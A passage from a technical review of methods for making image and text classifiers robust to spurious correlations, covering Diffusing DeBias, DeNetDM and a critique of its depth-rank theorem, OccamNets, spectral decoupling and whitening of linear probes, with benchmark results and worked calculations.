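Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, avoid memorisation by training the biased classifier only on synthetic images. To make these, they train a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, on the biased dataset. The synthetic images of each class mostly have its usual spurious attribute, so the classifier learns the bias but cannot memorise the real exceptions. The real images it misclassifies form the error set, which they use to estimate the groups for group DRO.

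This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 83.8% for JTT in the same comparison and 91.4% for group DRO with true group labels. On a dataset of young and old faces with a bias ratio of 99.5%, bias-conflicting accuracy was 71.4%, and rose to 74.7% when Ciranni and colleagues kept only the errors with unusually high loss. This filtered version did not reduce accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10, where it reached 84.2%, against 83.3% for ERM. The main disadvantage is the training time of the diffusion model, which was about 14 hours on 19,200 small images.

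Even with a better error set, the second network can still become biased or overfit. Zhao and colleagues found that when the extra weights were fixed, unbiased accuracy rose quickly at first, then declined as the network became biased again. They therefore adjust the weights throughout training so that bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples keep contributing similar amounts to the gradient. *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting* (2023) attributes LfF's weak results on a reduced Colored MNIST to overfitting on the few bias-conflicting images available, and its method creates new ones by combining existing samples.

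Another limitation of DeFund's linear form is that the main encoder learns from the biased images without correction, so extra weight in the classifier cannot restore a core attribute the encoder has lost. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) reports that resampling the data does not fix spurious correlations in self-supervised pretraining either. Its method, LateTVG, instead trains the encoder to produce representations that do not change with the spurious features.

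## Network depth as a constraint on rank

Park and colleagues lower the rank of a representation by adding a term to the training loss. DeNetDM (debiasing by network depth modulation) uses depth instead. If deeper networks can represent fewer directions, a deep network should keep a spurious attribute that needs few directions and drop a core attribute that needs many. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues therefore train a deep and a shallow network together, expecting the deep network to learn the spurious attribute and the shallow network to learn the core attribute.

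The premise that depth lowers rank comes mainly from Huh and colleagues. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) supports it for image classifiers, with experiments that vary the number and width of the fully connected layers on top of a convolutional network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the effective rank of the average output scores for each class fell with more of these layers and generally rose with their width. Neither dataset had an added spurious correlation, so the result does not show which attributes a deeper network drops.

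### The theorem

Theorem 2 of *DeNetDM* is meant to fill this gap. It concerns attributes A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ of increasing rank that are all equally informative about the label. According to the theorem, SGD finds a network that minimises

ℒ(f(φ(X)), Y) + Σ_d ‖φ_d(X̃) − Ω_d ⊙ A‖.

Here ℒ is the ordinary training loss, f is the classifier, φ is the rest of the network, φ_d is the output of layer d, and X̃ contains the inputs scaled to length one. Ω_d is a random mask that keeps attribute i with probability πᵢ(d) and deletes it otherwise. In words, each layer's output should match whichever attributes have survived to that depth. The survival probability is

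πᵢ(d) = O(ρ_d × rᵢ^(−d)),

where ρ_d is the effective rank at layer d and rᵢ is the rank of the attribute. For an attribute of rank 3, the factor rᵢ^(−d) is 1/27 at the third layer and 1/243 at the fifth. For an attribute of rank 1, it is always 1.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues give an example with two attributes, one of rank K and one of somewhat higher rank. A layer with 3K available dimensions can hold both. A deeper layer with K available dimensions can hold only the attribute of rank K, but the network can still predict the label because either attribute is enough.

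### Errors in the proof

The proof supposes that the attributes span R directions in total and that each layer deletes m of them. It gives the probability that a layer deletes an attribute of rank r as

C(m, r) / C(R, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This ratio is not a probability. If a layer deletes 9 of 10 directions, the ratio for an attribute of rank 4 is 126/10 = 12.6. The numerator should count the deletions that include all r of the attribute's directions, which is C(R − r, m − r). The probability is then 6/10.

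The proof also contradicts itself about the effect of rank. In one lemma, survival becomes more likely as rank increases, and in the next it becomes less likely. Either can be true, depending on what survival means, because an attribute with many directions is unlikely to lose all of them but also unlikely to keep all of them. The proof calculates the chance of losing all of them, but its later argument requires an attribute to keep all of them.

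The last step compares attributes of rank r + k and r, and obtains a ratio of survival probabilities of order (1 + k/r)^d. This ratio exceeds 1, although the higher-rank attribute is supposed to be less likely to survive. The proof then drops the 1 inside the brackets, which leaves (k/r)^d and produces the theorem's factor of r^(−d). With r = 3, k = 1 and four layers, dropping the 1 changes the value from 3.16 to 0.012.

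Even with correct probabilities, the proof would not show what SGD does, because it never analyses a gradient update. It assumes that SGD must select attributes in order of rank when space is short, which is most of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

### What random deletion does imply

Part of the argument can be repaired. If a layer deletes m of R directions at random, an attribute of rank r survives intact with probability

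C(R − r, m) / C(R, m).

The table shows this for 5 deletions out of 10, along with the probability that at least one of the attribute's directions survives.

| Rank of the attribute | Survives intact | Survives at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.917 |

Depth strengthens the preference for low rank. Suppose each layer independently keeps each direction with probability 0.9. An attribute of rank r survives d layers intact with probability 0.9^(rd). After three layers, the probability is 0.73 for rank 1 and 0.39 for rank 3. After five layers, the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.21, so the rank-1 attribute's advantage grows from a factor of 1.9 to a factor of 2.9.

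Applying this calculation to a trained network requires several assumptions.

- **Deletion is random.** Training tends to keep directions that reduce the loss, and gradient descent learns strong ones first. Deletion may also stop at some depth. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier theory in which, under certain conditions, weight decay makes the ranks of the layers in a very deep network converge to one value, the smallest dimension that can represent the data effectively.
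- **The attributes are equally informative.** In Colored MNIST with a bias ratio of 99%, colour is slightly less informative about the label than the digit's shape.
- **The attributes are perpendicular.** If they share directions, a single deletion can damage both.
- **An attribute is useless unless it survives whole.** A network can often classify most digits correctly from only part of the information about their shape.

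The spurious attribute must also have the lower rank. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues assign digit identity a higher rank than colour because it takes more bits to store, but bits do not measure rank. In the digit and colour code used earlier, both attributes have rank 9, so random deletion would favour neither. Shape occupies more directions than colour in an image's pixels, but a classifier needs to keep only what distinguishes the ten digits.

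### Decoding digits and colours at different depths

To test the theorem, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues measured how well linear probes could decode digit and colour from the last hidden layer of fully connected networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers. They fitted the probes using images in which digit and colour were unrelated.

In untrained networks, digits and colours both became harder to decode as depth increased, and accuracy fell faster for digits. Training the 3-layer and 5-layer networks with ERM on biased data quickly made colour easy to decode from both. Digits became easier to decode from the 3-layer network than from the 5-layer one, so the gap between colour and digit accuracy was wider in the deeper network. A similar pattern appeared on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 3-layer convolutional network and the deeper ResNet-20.

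These results fit the theorem but do not test its explanation, because they concern decodability rather than rank. They also come from early in training, and a deeper network may take longer to learn the harder attribute, as Qiu and colleagues found for networks with simpler spurious features.

The pattern is less regular in larger networks. After 200 training steps on Corrupted CIFAR-10, probes could decode the type of corruption almost perfectly from ResNets with 8, 32 and 50 layers. The probes' accuracy in decoding the object was 18.7%, 24.3% and 12.9% respectively, where chance is 10%. Accuracy was lowest for the 50-layer network, as predicted, but higher for the 32-layer network than for the 8-layer one.

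### Two branches and a target network

DeNetDM turns the difference between depths into a training method with two stages.

1. **Separate the attributes.** Train a deep and a shallow branch together on the biased data. Add their representations and pass the sum to a shared linear classifier, so that the predicted probabilities are softmax(f(z_deep + z_shallow)).
2. **Train the final network.** Freeze both branches. Train a new target network alongside the deep branch in the same way, while also training it to imitate the outputs of the shallow branch.

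The first stage is a product of experts, which multiplies the class probabilities of two models and rescales the results to sum to one. Because the classifier is linear, adding the representations has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.

A two-class example shows why this encourages the branches to specialise. Suppose the deep branch has learned the spurious attribute and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for bias-aligned samples and 0.01 for bias-conflicting ones. The shallow branch still gives 0.5 for both, so the combined probabilities are also 0.99 and 0.01. The gradient at the shallow branch's output is proportional to one minus the combined probability, so a bias-conflicting sample has 99 times the influence of a bias-aligned one. At a bias ratio of 99%, the two groups would have equal total influence.

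This resembles the weighting in LfF, although DeNetDM never computes weights explicitly. It could also work in reverse, with the shallow branch learning the spurious attribute first and leaving the core one to the deep branch. The difference in depth is supposed to prevent that.

The second stage trains a target network because the shallow branch may be too small to learn a complex core attribute well. The target network learns what the shallow branch has learned by imitating its outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. Training alongside the frozen deep branch discourages the target network from learning the spurious attribute again.

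Most of the improvement on bias-conflicting samples seems to come from the first stage. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with a bias ratio of 99%, accuracy on these samples was 37.4% after the first stage and 39.5% after both. On Colored MNIST, it was 83.3% after the first stage and 84.4% after both. Without distillation, the second stage reduced accuracy to 35.7% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 81.5% on Colored MNIST.

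### Results

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues report the share of bias-conflicting samples in each training set, converted here to bias ratios. The table shows unbiased accuracy. The best rival is whichever of four methods did best without group labels: JTT, LfF, Lee and colleagues' feature augmentation, or logit correction, which adjusts the classifier's scores and mixes training samples.

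| Dataset | Bias ratio | ERM (%) | Best rival (%) | DeNetDM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34 | 63.48 | 74.72 |
| | 99% | 50.34 | 78.41 | 85.22 |
| | 98% | 62.29 | 83.63 | 89.29 |
| | 95% | 77.63 | 88.29 | 93.54 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 23.08 | 34.56 | 38.93 |
| | 99% | 25.82 | 37.34 | 44.20 |
| | 98% | 30.06 | 47.81 | 47.35 |
| | 95% | 39.42 | 54.55 | 56.30 |

On Colored MNIST, DeNetDM's lead over the best rival grows as bias-conflicting samples become rarer. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, its lead is largest at a bias ratio of 99%, but logit correction is slightly ahead at 98%. DeNetDM beats group DRO in every row except the last, where group DRO reaches 57.32% using group labels.

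On a smaller version of CelebA, DeNetDM reached 81.04% accuracy on women who are not blond, compared with 76.80% for JTT and 47.02% for ERM. These figures are not comparable with the CelebA results in earlier sections, both because the dataset is smaller and because the rarest group in the full dataset is blond men.

On BFFHQ, the dataset of young and old faces, DeNetDM's accuracy on bias-conflicting images was 75.7%, against 70.0% for logit correction. Ciranni and colleagues later listed DeNetDM's figure as an average accuracy, which made their own average of 81.3% look clearly better. On bias-conflicting images alone, their filtered version did about as well as DeNetDM.

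DeNetDM did less well on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, where its worst-group accuracy was 68.33%, compared with 58.6% for ERM, 69.3% for JTT and 70.3% for logit correction. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues applied the method there without tuning it.

DeNetDM needs no labels for the spurious attribute in its training images, but for the image datasets, the researchers tuned its settings extensively on a small unbiased validation set that had these labels. Its best results therefore still depended on some labels. JTT's accuracy fell sharply when Liu and colleagues chose its settings without group labels, and DeNetDM might have a similar weakness. The DeNetDM researchers warn that the method may depend on delicate tuning, and that several spurious attributes at once could be hard to separate.

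### Does depth decide which branch learns the bias?

The best evidence that depth matters comes from a comparison with branches of equal depth. The table shows the accuracy of each branch on its own after the first stage, at a bias ratio of 99%. Values after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

| Dataset | Branch | Trained with | Bias-conflicting accuracy (%) | Bias-aligned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
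| Colored MNIST | 5 layers | 5 layers | 44.9 ± 22.3 | 74.9 |
| | 5 layers | 5 layers | 17.3 ± 7.9 | 88.6 |
| | 5 layers | 3 layers | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 99.9 |
| | 3 layers | 5 layers | 83.2 ± 1.0 | 88.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20 | 19.5 ± 11.2 | 85.8 |
| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20 | 24.4 ± 16.9 | 87.0 |
| | ResNet-20 | 3-layer CNN | 3.0 ± 1.3 | 99.3 |
| | 3-layer CNN | ResNet-20 | 38.5 ± 1.0 | 76.7 |

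When the branches had equal depth, the outcome varied greatly between runs, and neither branch consistently learned the core attribute. When the depths differed, the deep branch became almost completely biased in every run. Even on Colored MNIST with a bias ratio of only 80%, the deep branch classified 3.2% of bias-conflicting images correctly, compared with 94.5% for the shallow branch.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the deep branch learned the spurious attribute whether it had more parameters than the shallow branch, about as many, or fewer, so the number of parameters does not explain which branch learned it. The shallow branch was most accurate on bias-conflicting samples when it had more parameters than the deep one, at 39.1% compared with about 29% in the other two cases.

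Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also conclude that a larger difference in depth works better, but their results are mixed.

| Shallow branch | Deep branch | Difference | Bias-conflicting accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 4 layers | 1 | 72.2 |
| 6 layers | 7 layers | 1 | 80.4 |
| 3 layers | 5 layers | 2 | 80.5 |
| 6 layers | 8 layers | 2 | 69.6 |
| 3 layers | 7 layers | 4 | 87.4 |
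| 4 layers | 8 layers | 4 | 91.2 |

The two pairs with a difference of four layers did best. But when the shallow branch had six layers, a deep branch with seven worked better than one with eight. There are no standard deviations for these results, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The pair with six and seven layers also raises a problem for the rank explanation. A 5-layer branch learned the colour when trained with a 3-layer one, but a 6-layer branch apparently learned the digit when trained with a 7-layer one. A 6-layer network must therefore be able to represent the digit. Depth seems to influence which feature each branch learns, rather than setting a fixed limit on what each can represent.

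A more direct test of the explanation would use two branches of equal depth and apply Park and colleagues' rank loss to only one. If rank determines which branch learns the spurious attribute, the branch with the rank loss should consistently learn it.

### Other evidence on depth

No later study seems to have tested the theorem directly, but several experiments bear on the link between depth and spurious correlations. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic data with two features, each encoded along one random direction of a 100-dimensional input. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the spurious one 85%, but the spurious signal was 64 times as strong. Deeper networks relied more on the spurious feature, measured relative to the best possible classifier.

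This supports the claim that depth increases reliance on spurious attributes, but not the explanation based on their rank. Both features had rank 1, so random deletion would affect them equally, and the spurious feature's only advantage was its strength.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined where in a network the damage occurs. They trained the early layers on biased images and the later layers on matching images without the bias, then varied where the switch took place. They used four architectures pretrained on ImageNet, and three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and CIFAR-10 with a digit added as a watermark.

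At the higher of two bias levels, training only the final linear layer on unbiased images removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors caused by the bias. Most of these errors therefore came from the classifier rather than the representation, which agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' results from refitting the last layer. Most of the rest arose in the layers just before the classifier. The theorem instead predicts that the core attribute becomes steadily less likely to survive with each layer.

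In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) assign the opposite roles to shallow and deep layers. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise attributes such as blond hair in CelebA, and found that linear probes generally decoded gender better from shallow layers than from deep ones. Their method therefore uses a deep layer as the teacher. The method clusters the images of each class by their shallow representations, which tends to group images that share an attribute such as gender. It then trains the network so that the shallow representations of each cluster resemble the deep representations of the whole class.

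The two findings are compatible because Bayasi and colleagues compare layers within one network, while DeNetDM compares the last hidden layers of networks with different depths. A deep layer can contain less information about gender than an earlier layer of the same network and still contain more than the last hidden layer of a shallower network.

Like DeNetDM, OccamNets favour shallow networks, but they are based on a different idea of simplicity. In DeNetDM, the spurious attribute is the simple one. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) argue that a simple solution would use only the object's shape, while a complex one would use every available clue, including colour, texture and background. They therefore designed OccamNets to use only as much depth as each image needs and to base their answers on few parts of the image.

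An OccamNet has a classifier, or exit, after each of its four main blocks. Training deliberately makes the first exit biased by giving more weight to samples it already classifies well, and the network never uses this exit for its final answers. Each later exit gives more weight to samples that the previous one classifies poorly. A gate at each exit learns to predict whether the answer there is correct, and the network stops when the gate predicts that it is.

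Shrestha and colleagues tested this on Biased MNIST, where six attributes, including the digit's size, its colour and the background texture, each match the digit 95% of the time. An OccamNet based on ResNet-18 reached 65.0% unbiased accuracy, against 36.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 48.6% for the best rival method, which used group labels. The OccamNet classified about 60% of the images at the earliest exit it could use for predictions. On BAR, which contains photographs of people performing actions in typical places, its gain over the ordinary network was 1.3 percentage points, less than the standard deviation between runs.

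Both the multiple exits and the restriction on image regions contributed to the result on Biased MNIST. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with a single exit at the end and to 48.2% without the restriction. Giving all samples equal weight raised accuracy slightly, to 66.3%, so the deliberately biased exit was not responsible for the gain. Shrestha and colleagues did not measure rank, and the benefit of early exits does not require the spurious attribute to occupy fewer directions than the core one.

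## Equalising the spectrum with spectral decoupling and whitening

Park and colleagues lower a network's rank to obtain a biased model whose mistakes help identify bias-conflicting samples. The opposite strategy trains a single model and removes the advantage of strong directions in its representation. If the representation encodes the core attribute weakly, the model may then use that attribute without anyone first identifying the bias-conflicting samples.

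### Gradient starvation

Part of the advantage of strong features comes from the loss function. With two classes labelled −1 and +1, the cross-entropy loss on a sample is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the network's output multiplied by the label. This loss has a gradient of size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the margin is 0 and 0.0067 when it is 5. If colour alone gives an image a margin of 5, that image contributes about 1/75 as much to learning the digit's shape as it did at the start.

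*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and suggested that it might help explain why networks generalise, because a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual samples. But such a network also fails to learn rare but informative features.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect on points in a plane. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

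They also proved a version of this for very wide networks, whose weights hardly change during training. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The proof covers two features of unequal strength that occur in the same examples, and assumes that the features overlap only slightly and that the penalty on the weights is small.

### Spectral decoupling

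Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on the weights with one on the outputs. The loss becomes

Σ [log(1 + e^(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (μ/2) ŷᵢ²],

where ŷᵢ is the output for sample i, yᵢ is its label and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In their equations for wide networks, the ordinary weight penalty couples the learning of different features through their strengths. With the penalty on outputs, the strengths cancel.

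If the network can produce any output on any training sample, the loss is lowest when every sample has the same margin m, where μm(1 + e^m) = 1. For μ = 0.1, this margin is 1.63, which gives the correct label a probability of 84%. A network that relies on colour is far from this solution, because its margins are positive on bias-aligned samples and negative on bias-conflicting ones.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on a two-class version of Colored MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier based on shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. ERM reached 23.7% test accuracy. Spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. Two methods that require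 training data from several environments with different biases reached 67.1% and 68.7%.

The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. On blank images with misleading colours, this network and the ERM network were each right only 9.4% of the time. When the images also contained digits, accuracy rose to 67.2% with spectral decoupling and 23.9% with ERM. The penalty had kept the network's response to colour small enough for shape to outweigh it.

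On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% with ERM to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy. But the spectral decoupling result came from a variant that pulls the outputs towards a target value instead of zero, with a separate target and penalty strength for each class. Only 15% of the training faces are blond, so part of the gain may come from correcting the class imbalance.

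Both results also depended on careful tuning. Researchers conventionally choose settings for this version of Colored MNIST on the test data, and Pezeshki and colleagues caution that the result shows only that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) reports a similar dependence on tuning for images with an artificial dominant feature. The simpler of two variants gave no improvement, and the other raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over weight decay, but only after extensive tuning on the test set.

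### Why linear classifiers favour strong directions

Holstege and colleagues study the same preference in linear probes, where they can derive it exactly. They start from logistic regression with a small ridge penalty. If some linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the solution approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier as the penalty shrinks to zero. The max-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared coefficients among those that give every training sample a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction.

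The derivation uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix as coordinates, after subtracting the mean.

1. Let xₖ be a sample's coordinate along the k-th eigenvector. Its variance is the eigenvalue λₖ.
2. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, zₖ = xₖ/√λₖ, so every zₖ has a variance of 1.
3. A coefficient wₖ on xₖ has the same effect on the output as a coefficient vₖ = √λₖ wₖ on zₖ, since wₖxₖ = vₖzₖ.
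4. The sum that the max-margin classifier minimises is therefore Σ wₖ² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

The classifier adds little to this sum when it uses a direction with a large eigenvalue. In the digit and colour code at a bias ratio of 99%, the nine directions in which digit and colour vary together have 179 times the variance of the nine in which they vary in opposition. Using one of the weaker directions, which separate digit from colour, to the same extent therefore adds 179 times as much to the sum.

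If the probe is fitted to whitened data instead, the sum becomes Σ vₖ², which weights every direction equally. Whitening has the same effect on a ridge penalty of any fixed size. In the earlier regression example based on Bombari and Mondelli, the label depended only on the core number, but a penalty of 1 made the model rely heavily on a strong spurious number. With unlimited whitened data, the same penalty would halve every coefficient, so the spurious coefficient, which is zero without a penalty, would stay zero.

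Standardisation, a more common preprocessing step, gives each component of the representation a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations between components unchanged. In the two-number Waterbirds example at a bias ratio of 95%, both numbers already have a variance of 1, so standardising them leaves one direction with 19 times the variance of the other.

### The link between the two methods

Holstege and colleagues also prove that for a linear model, spectral decoupling with a target of zero is the same as ridge-penalised logistic regression on whitened data. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the squared outputs over n samples add up to

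Σᵢ ŷᵢ² = (n − 1) Σₖ vₖ².

Dividing the spectral decoupling loss by n turns its penalty into

(μ/2n) Σᵢ ŷᵢ² = [μ(n − 1)/2n] Σₖ vₖ²,

which is a ridge penalty on the whitened coefficients. The rest of the loss depends only on the outputs, which are the same in both coordinate systems. For 1,000 samples and μ = 0.1, the matching ridge penalty is 0.04995.

The equivalence does not cover the CelebA variant with nonzero targets. It also does not cover a deep network whose features change during training, because whitening a representation after training cannot change what the network learned.

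The same identity applies to margins, because each squared output equals the squared margin of that sample. The max-margin classifier on whitened data therefore minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at or above 1. It avoids margins larger than necessary, such as those that a strong spurious attribute gives to bias-aligned samples. Puli and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that uniform margins help against spurious correlations.

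### The theorem with numbers

Holstege and colleagues analyse artificial data with one core feature, one spurious feature and q noise coordinates. The core feature is the label plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature is a ±1 attribute plus noise of the same size, with the sum multiplied by a scale γ. The attribute has correlation ρ with the label in the training data.

Their theorem gives the coefficients of the whitened max-margin classifier as the numbers of samples and noise coordinates grow together, with q/n approaching a constant ψ above 1. Writing ζ = 1 + σ², they approach

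core: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²), spurious: ρσ²/[γ(ζ² − ρ²)].

With σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.8 and γ = 5, the core coefficient is 0.973 and the spurious coefficient is 0.004. The spurious feature takes values near ±5, so it changes the output by only about 0.02, compared with 0.97 for the core feature. Doubling γ would halve the spurious coefficient and leave the spurious feature's contribution unchanged.

The result is less favourable when the correlation is stronger. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a bias ratio of only 90%. The table applies the formulas to higher ratios.

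| Bias ratio | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient | Contribution of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.973 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 0.952 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.831 | 0.033 | 0.16 |
| 99.5% | 0.748 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.581 | 0.083 | 0.41 |

As the bias ratio approaches 100%, both contributions approach 0.498. The classifier then relies equally on the two features, because the data don't show which one determines the label.

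The theorem excludes a perfect correlation. If the correlation is perfect and the features contain no noise, every sample lies at (1, 5) or (−1, −5), apart from the noise coordinates. The two features share one direction, and whitening can rescale the data along it but cannot separate the features. The smallest coefficients that classify these points with a margin of 1 are 1/26 for the core feature and 5/26 for the spurious one. The spurious feature then supplies 96% of the output, and the classifier misclassifies every bias-conflicting sample.

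Whitening also needs many samples to approach the limits in the table. In the proof, the coefficients are X⁺y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the data matrix. This is the same as ordinary least squares on the original data, choosing the smallest coefficients that reproduce every label exactly. With more coordinates than samples, plain whitening therefore still somewhat favours strong directions. This preference disappears in the limit because the noise coordinates act like a ridge penalty that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

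Holstege and colleagues' simulations use 1,000 samples and noise with a total variance of 400. With 2,000 noise coordinates and a bias ratio of 90%, the formulas in the proof give a core coefficient of about 0.64 and a spurious coefficient of about 0.057. The spurious feature then contributes 0.28 to the output instead of 0.02.

### Nearly equal numbers of samples and dimensions

Plain whitening works worst when there are about as many dimensions as samples. The estimated covariance matrix then has some eigenvalues close to zero, even though the true variances are larger. Whitening divides by the square roots of these eigenvalues, which greatly amplifies a few noise directions that the classifier then uses to fit the labels.

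By the theorem's formula for the noise coefficients, the harm grows quickly as the number of noise coordinates falls towards the number of samples. With twice as many noise coordinates as samples, they add random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.10 to the output on new data. With only 1% more, the standard deviation is 0.99, as large as the contribution of the core feature, and accuracy on bias-conflicting samples falls from nearly 100% to about 83%. In the simulations, worst-group accuracy after plain whitening also dropped sharply where the number of noise coordinates equalled the number of samples.

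Noise alone is unlikely to fit the labels when there are clearly fewer coordinates than samples. If coordinates far outnumber samples, the fit spreads over many small coefficients whose contributions largely cancel out on new data.

To reduce the problem, Holstege and colleagues estimate the covariance matrix with a nonlinear shrinkage method by Ledoit and Wolf. It keeps the estimated eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue separately to bring the matrix as close as possible to the true one. The correction can be large even with more than twice as many samples as dimensions. Waterbirds, for example, has 4,795 training images, and the standard representation has 2,048 dimensions. If all the true variances were 1, the estimated eigenvalues would range from about 0.12 to 2.7, according to random matrix theory. Plain whitening would then give the direction with the smallest estimated eigenvalue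 about eight times its proper variance.

The correction improved average results on two real datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, but not by a statistically significant amount. On a third, MultiNLI, which has over 200,000 training examples, the two estimates gave almost the same results.

### Results on the benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They then fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer, weighting each class equally. They chose the ridge penalty with the highest accuracy averaged over classes, so neither training nor tuning used group labels.

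Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing. It also raised it significantly on CelebA, but did not change it significantly on MultiNLI. Accuracy averaged equally over the groups followed the same pattern, so the gains were not offset by losses in other groups. Results were similar with a newer vision transformer and a newer language model, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

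To check the explanation, Holstege and colleagues measured each classifier's simplicity as the variance of its output after scaling its coefficient vector to length one. This variance is high when the classifier relies on high-variance directions. ERM probes scored high without preprocessing and much lower with whitening. On MultiNLI, whitening also made the classifier less simple, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this dataset, and that a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

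Standardisation is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It also made the classifiers less simple, though less so than whitening. Yet on Waterbirds it scored 23.6 points below whitening, which means it did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. A classifier that relies less on strong directions is therefore not necessarily more robust, because it also matters which weaker directions it uses instead.

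They then added whitening to three existing methods that fit a new last layer. DFR fits it on data with the same number of samples from each group. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) gives more weight to samples where the original network assigned a low probability to the correct label. NeuronTune discards some components of the representation before fitting the layer. The table shows how whitening changed worst-group accuracy.

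| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM probe | 13.5 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| DFR | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| AFR | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| NeuronTune | Higher only than with standardisation | No significant change | 0.8 points lower |

Whitening also lowered AFR's average over the groups on CelebA by 0.8 points. Holstege and colleagues attribute the mixed results to overlap with the three methods, which had already made the classifiers less simple in most cases. DFR on Waterbirds showed both the largest fall in simplicity and the largest gain.

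The DFR gain is surprising given the sample size. The smallest group in the validation set used for Waterbirds has 13 images, so each balanced sample contains at most 52 images, far fewer than the 2,048 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from 52 images has rank at most 51. DFR averages ten probes fitted to different samples, which may make the result less sensitive to errors in any one estimate.

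### When strong directions are useful

The main objection to whitening is that large eigenvalues can belong to useful features. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved this in a general form in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. Their proof covers any network whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights with no preferred direction. The predictions of such a network can depend on the data only through the labels and the dot products between pairs of samples, and whitening removes information from these dot products.

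In the extreme case, the data have at least as many dimensions as samples, and the training and test sets are whitened together. The dot product of any two different samples is then zero, so a test image is no more similar to images of its own class than to images of other classes. Linear models and fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 data whitened this way performed at chance.

When Wadia and colleagues calculated the whitening from the training data alone, the networks generalised, but less well than without whitening. For fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a gap of 20% remained even with about ten times as many samples as dimensions. Convolutional networks also did worse with whitening, although the theorem does not cover them.

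A linear model shows why whitening can hurt even with plenty of data. Gradient descent learns a direction with eigenvalue λ at a rate proportional to λ. With eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, it has learned 99% of the first direction and 5% of the second at time 0.5. If the weak direction is mostly noise, stopping then gives a good model. After whitening, the model learns both directions at the same speed, so early stopping can no longer keep the signal while leaving out the noise.

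Optimisers can remove the preference for strong directions too. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count in a cycle from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The network trained with SGD handled −2 nearly as well as 2, but the one trained with Muon, which equalises the singular values of each update, did poorly. The SGD network mainly used one attention head for the whole task, while the Muon network spread the task over both heads and learned the steps more separately. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes a task in which speeding up the component learned later does help, but does not conclude that removing simplicity bias always improves generalisation.

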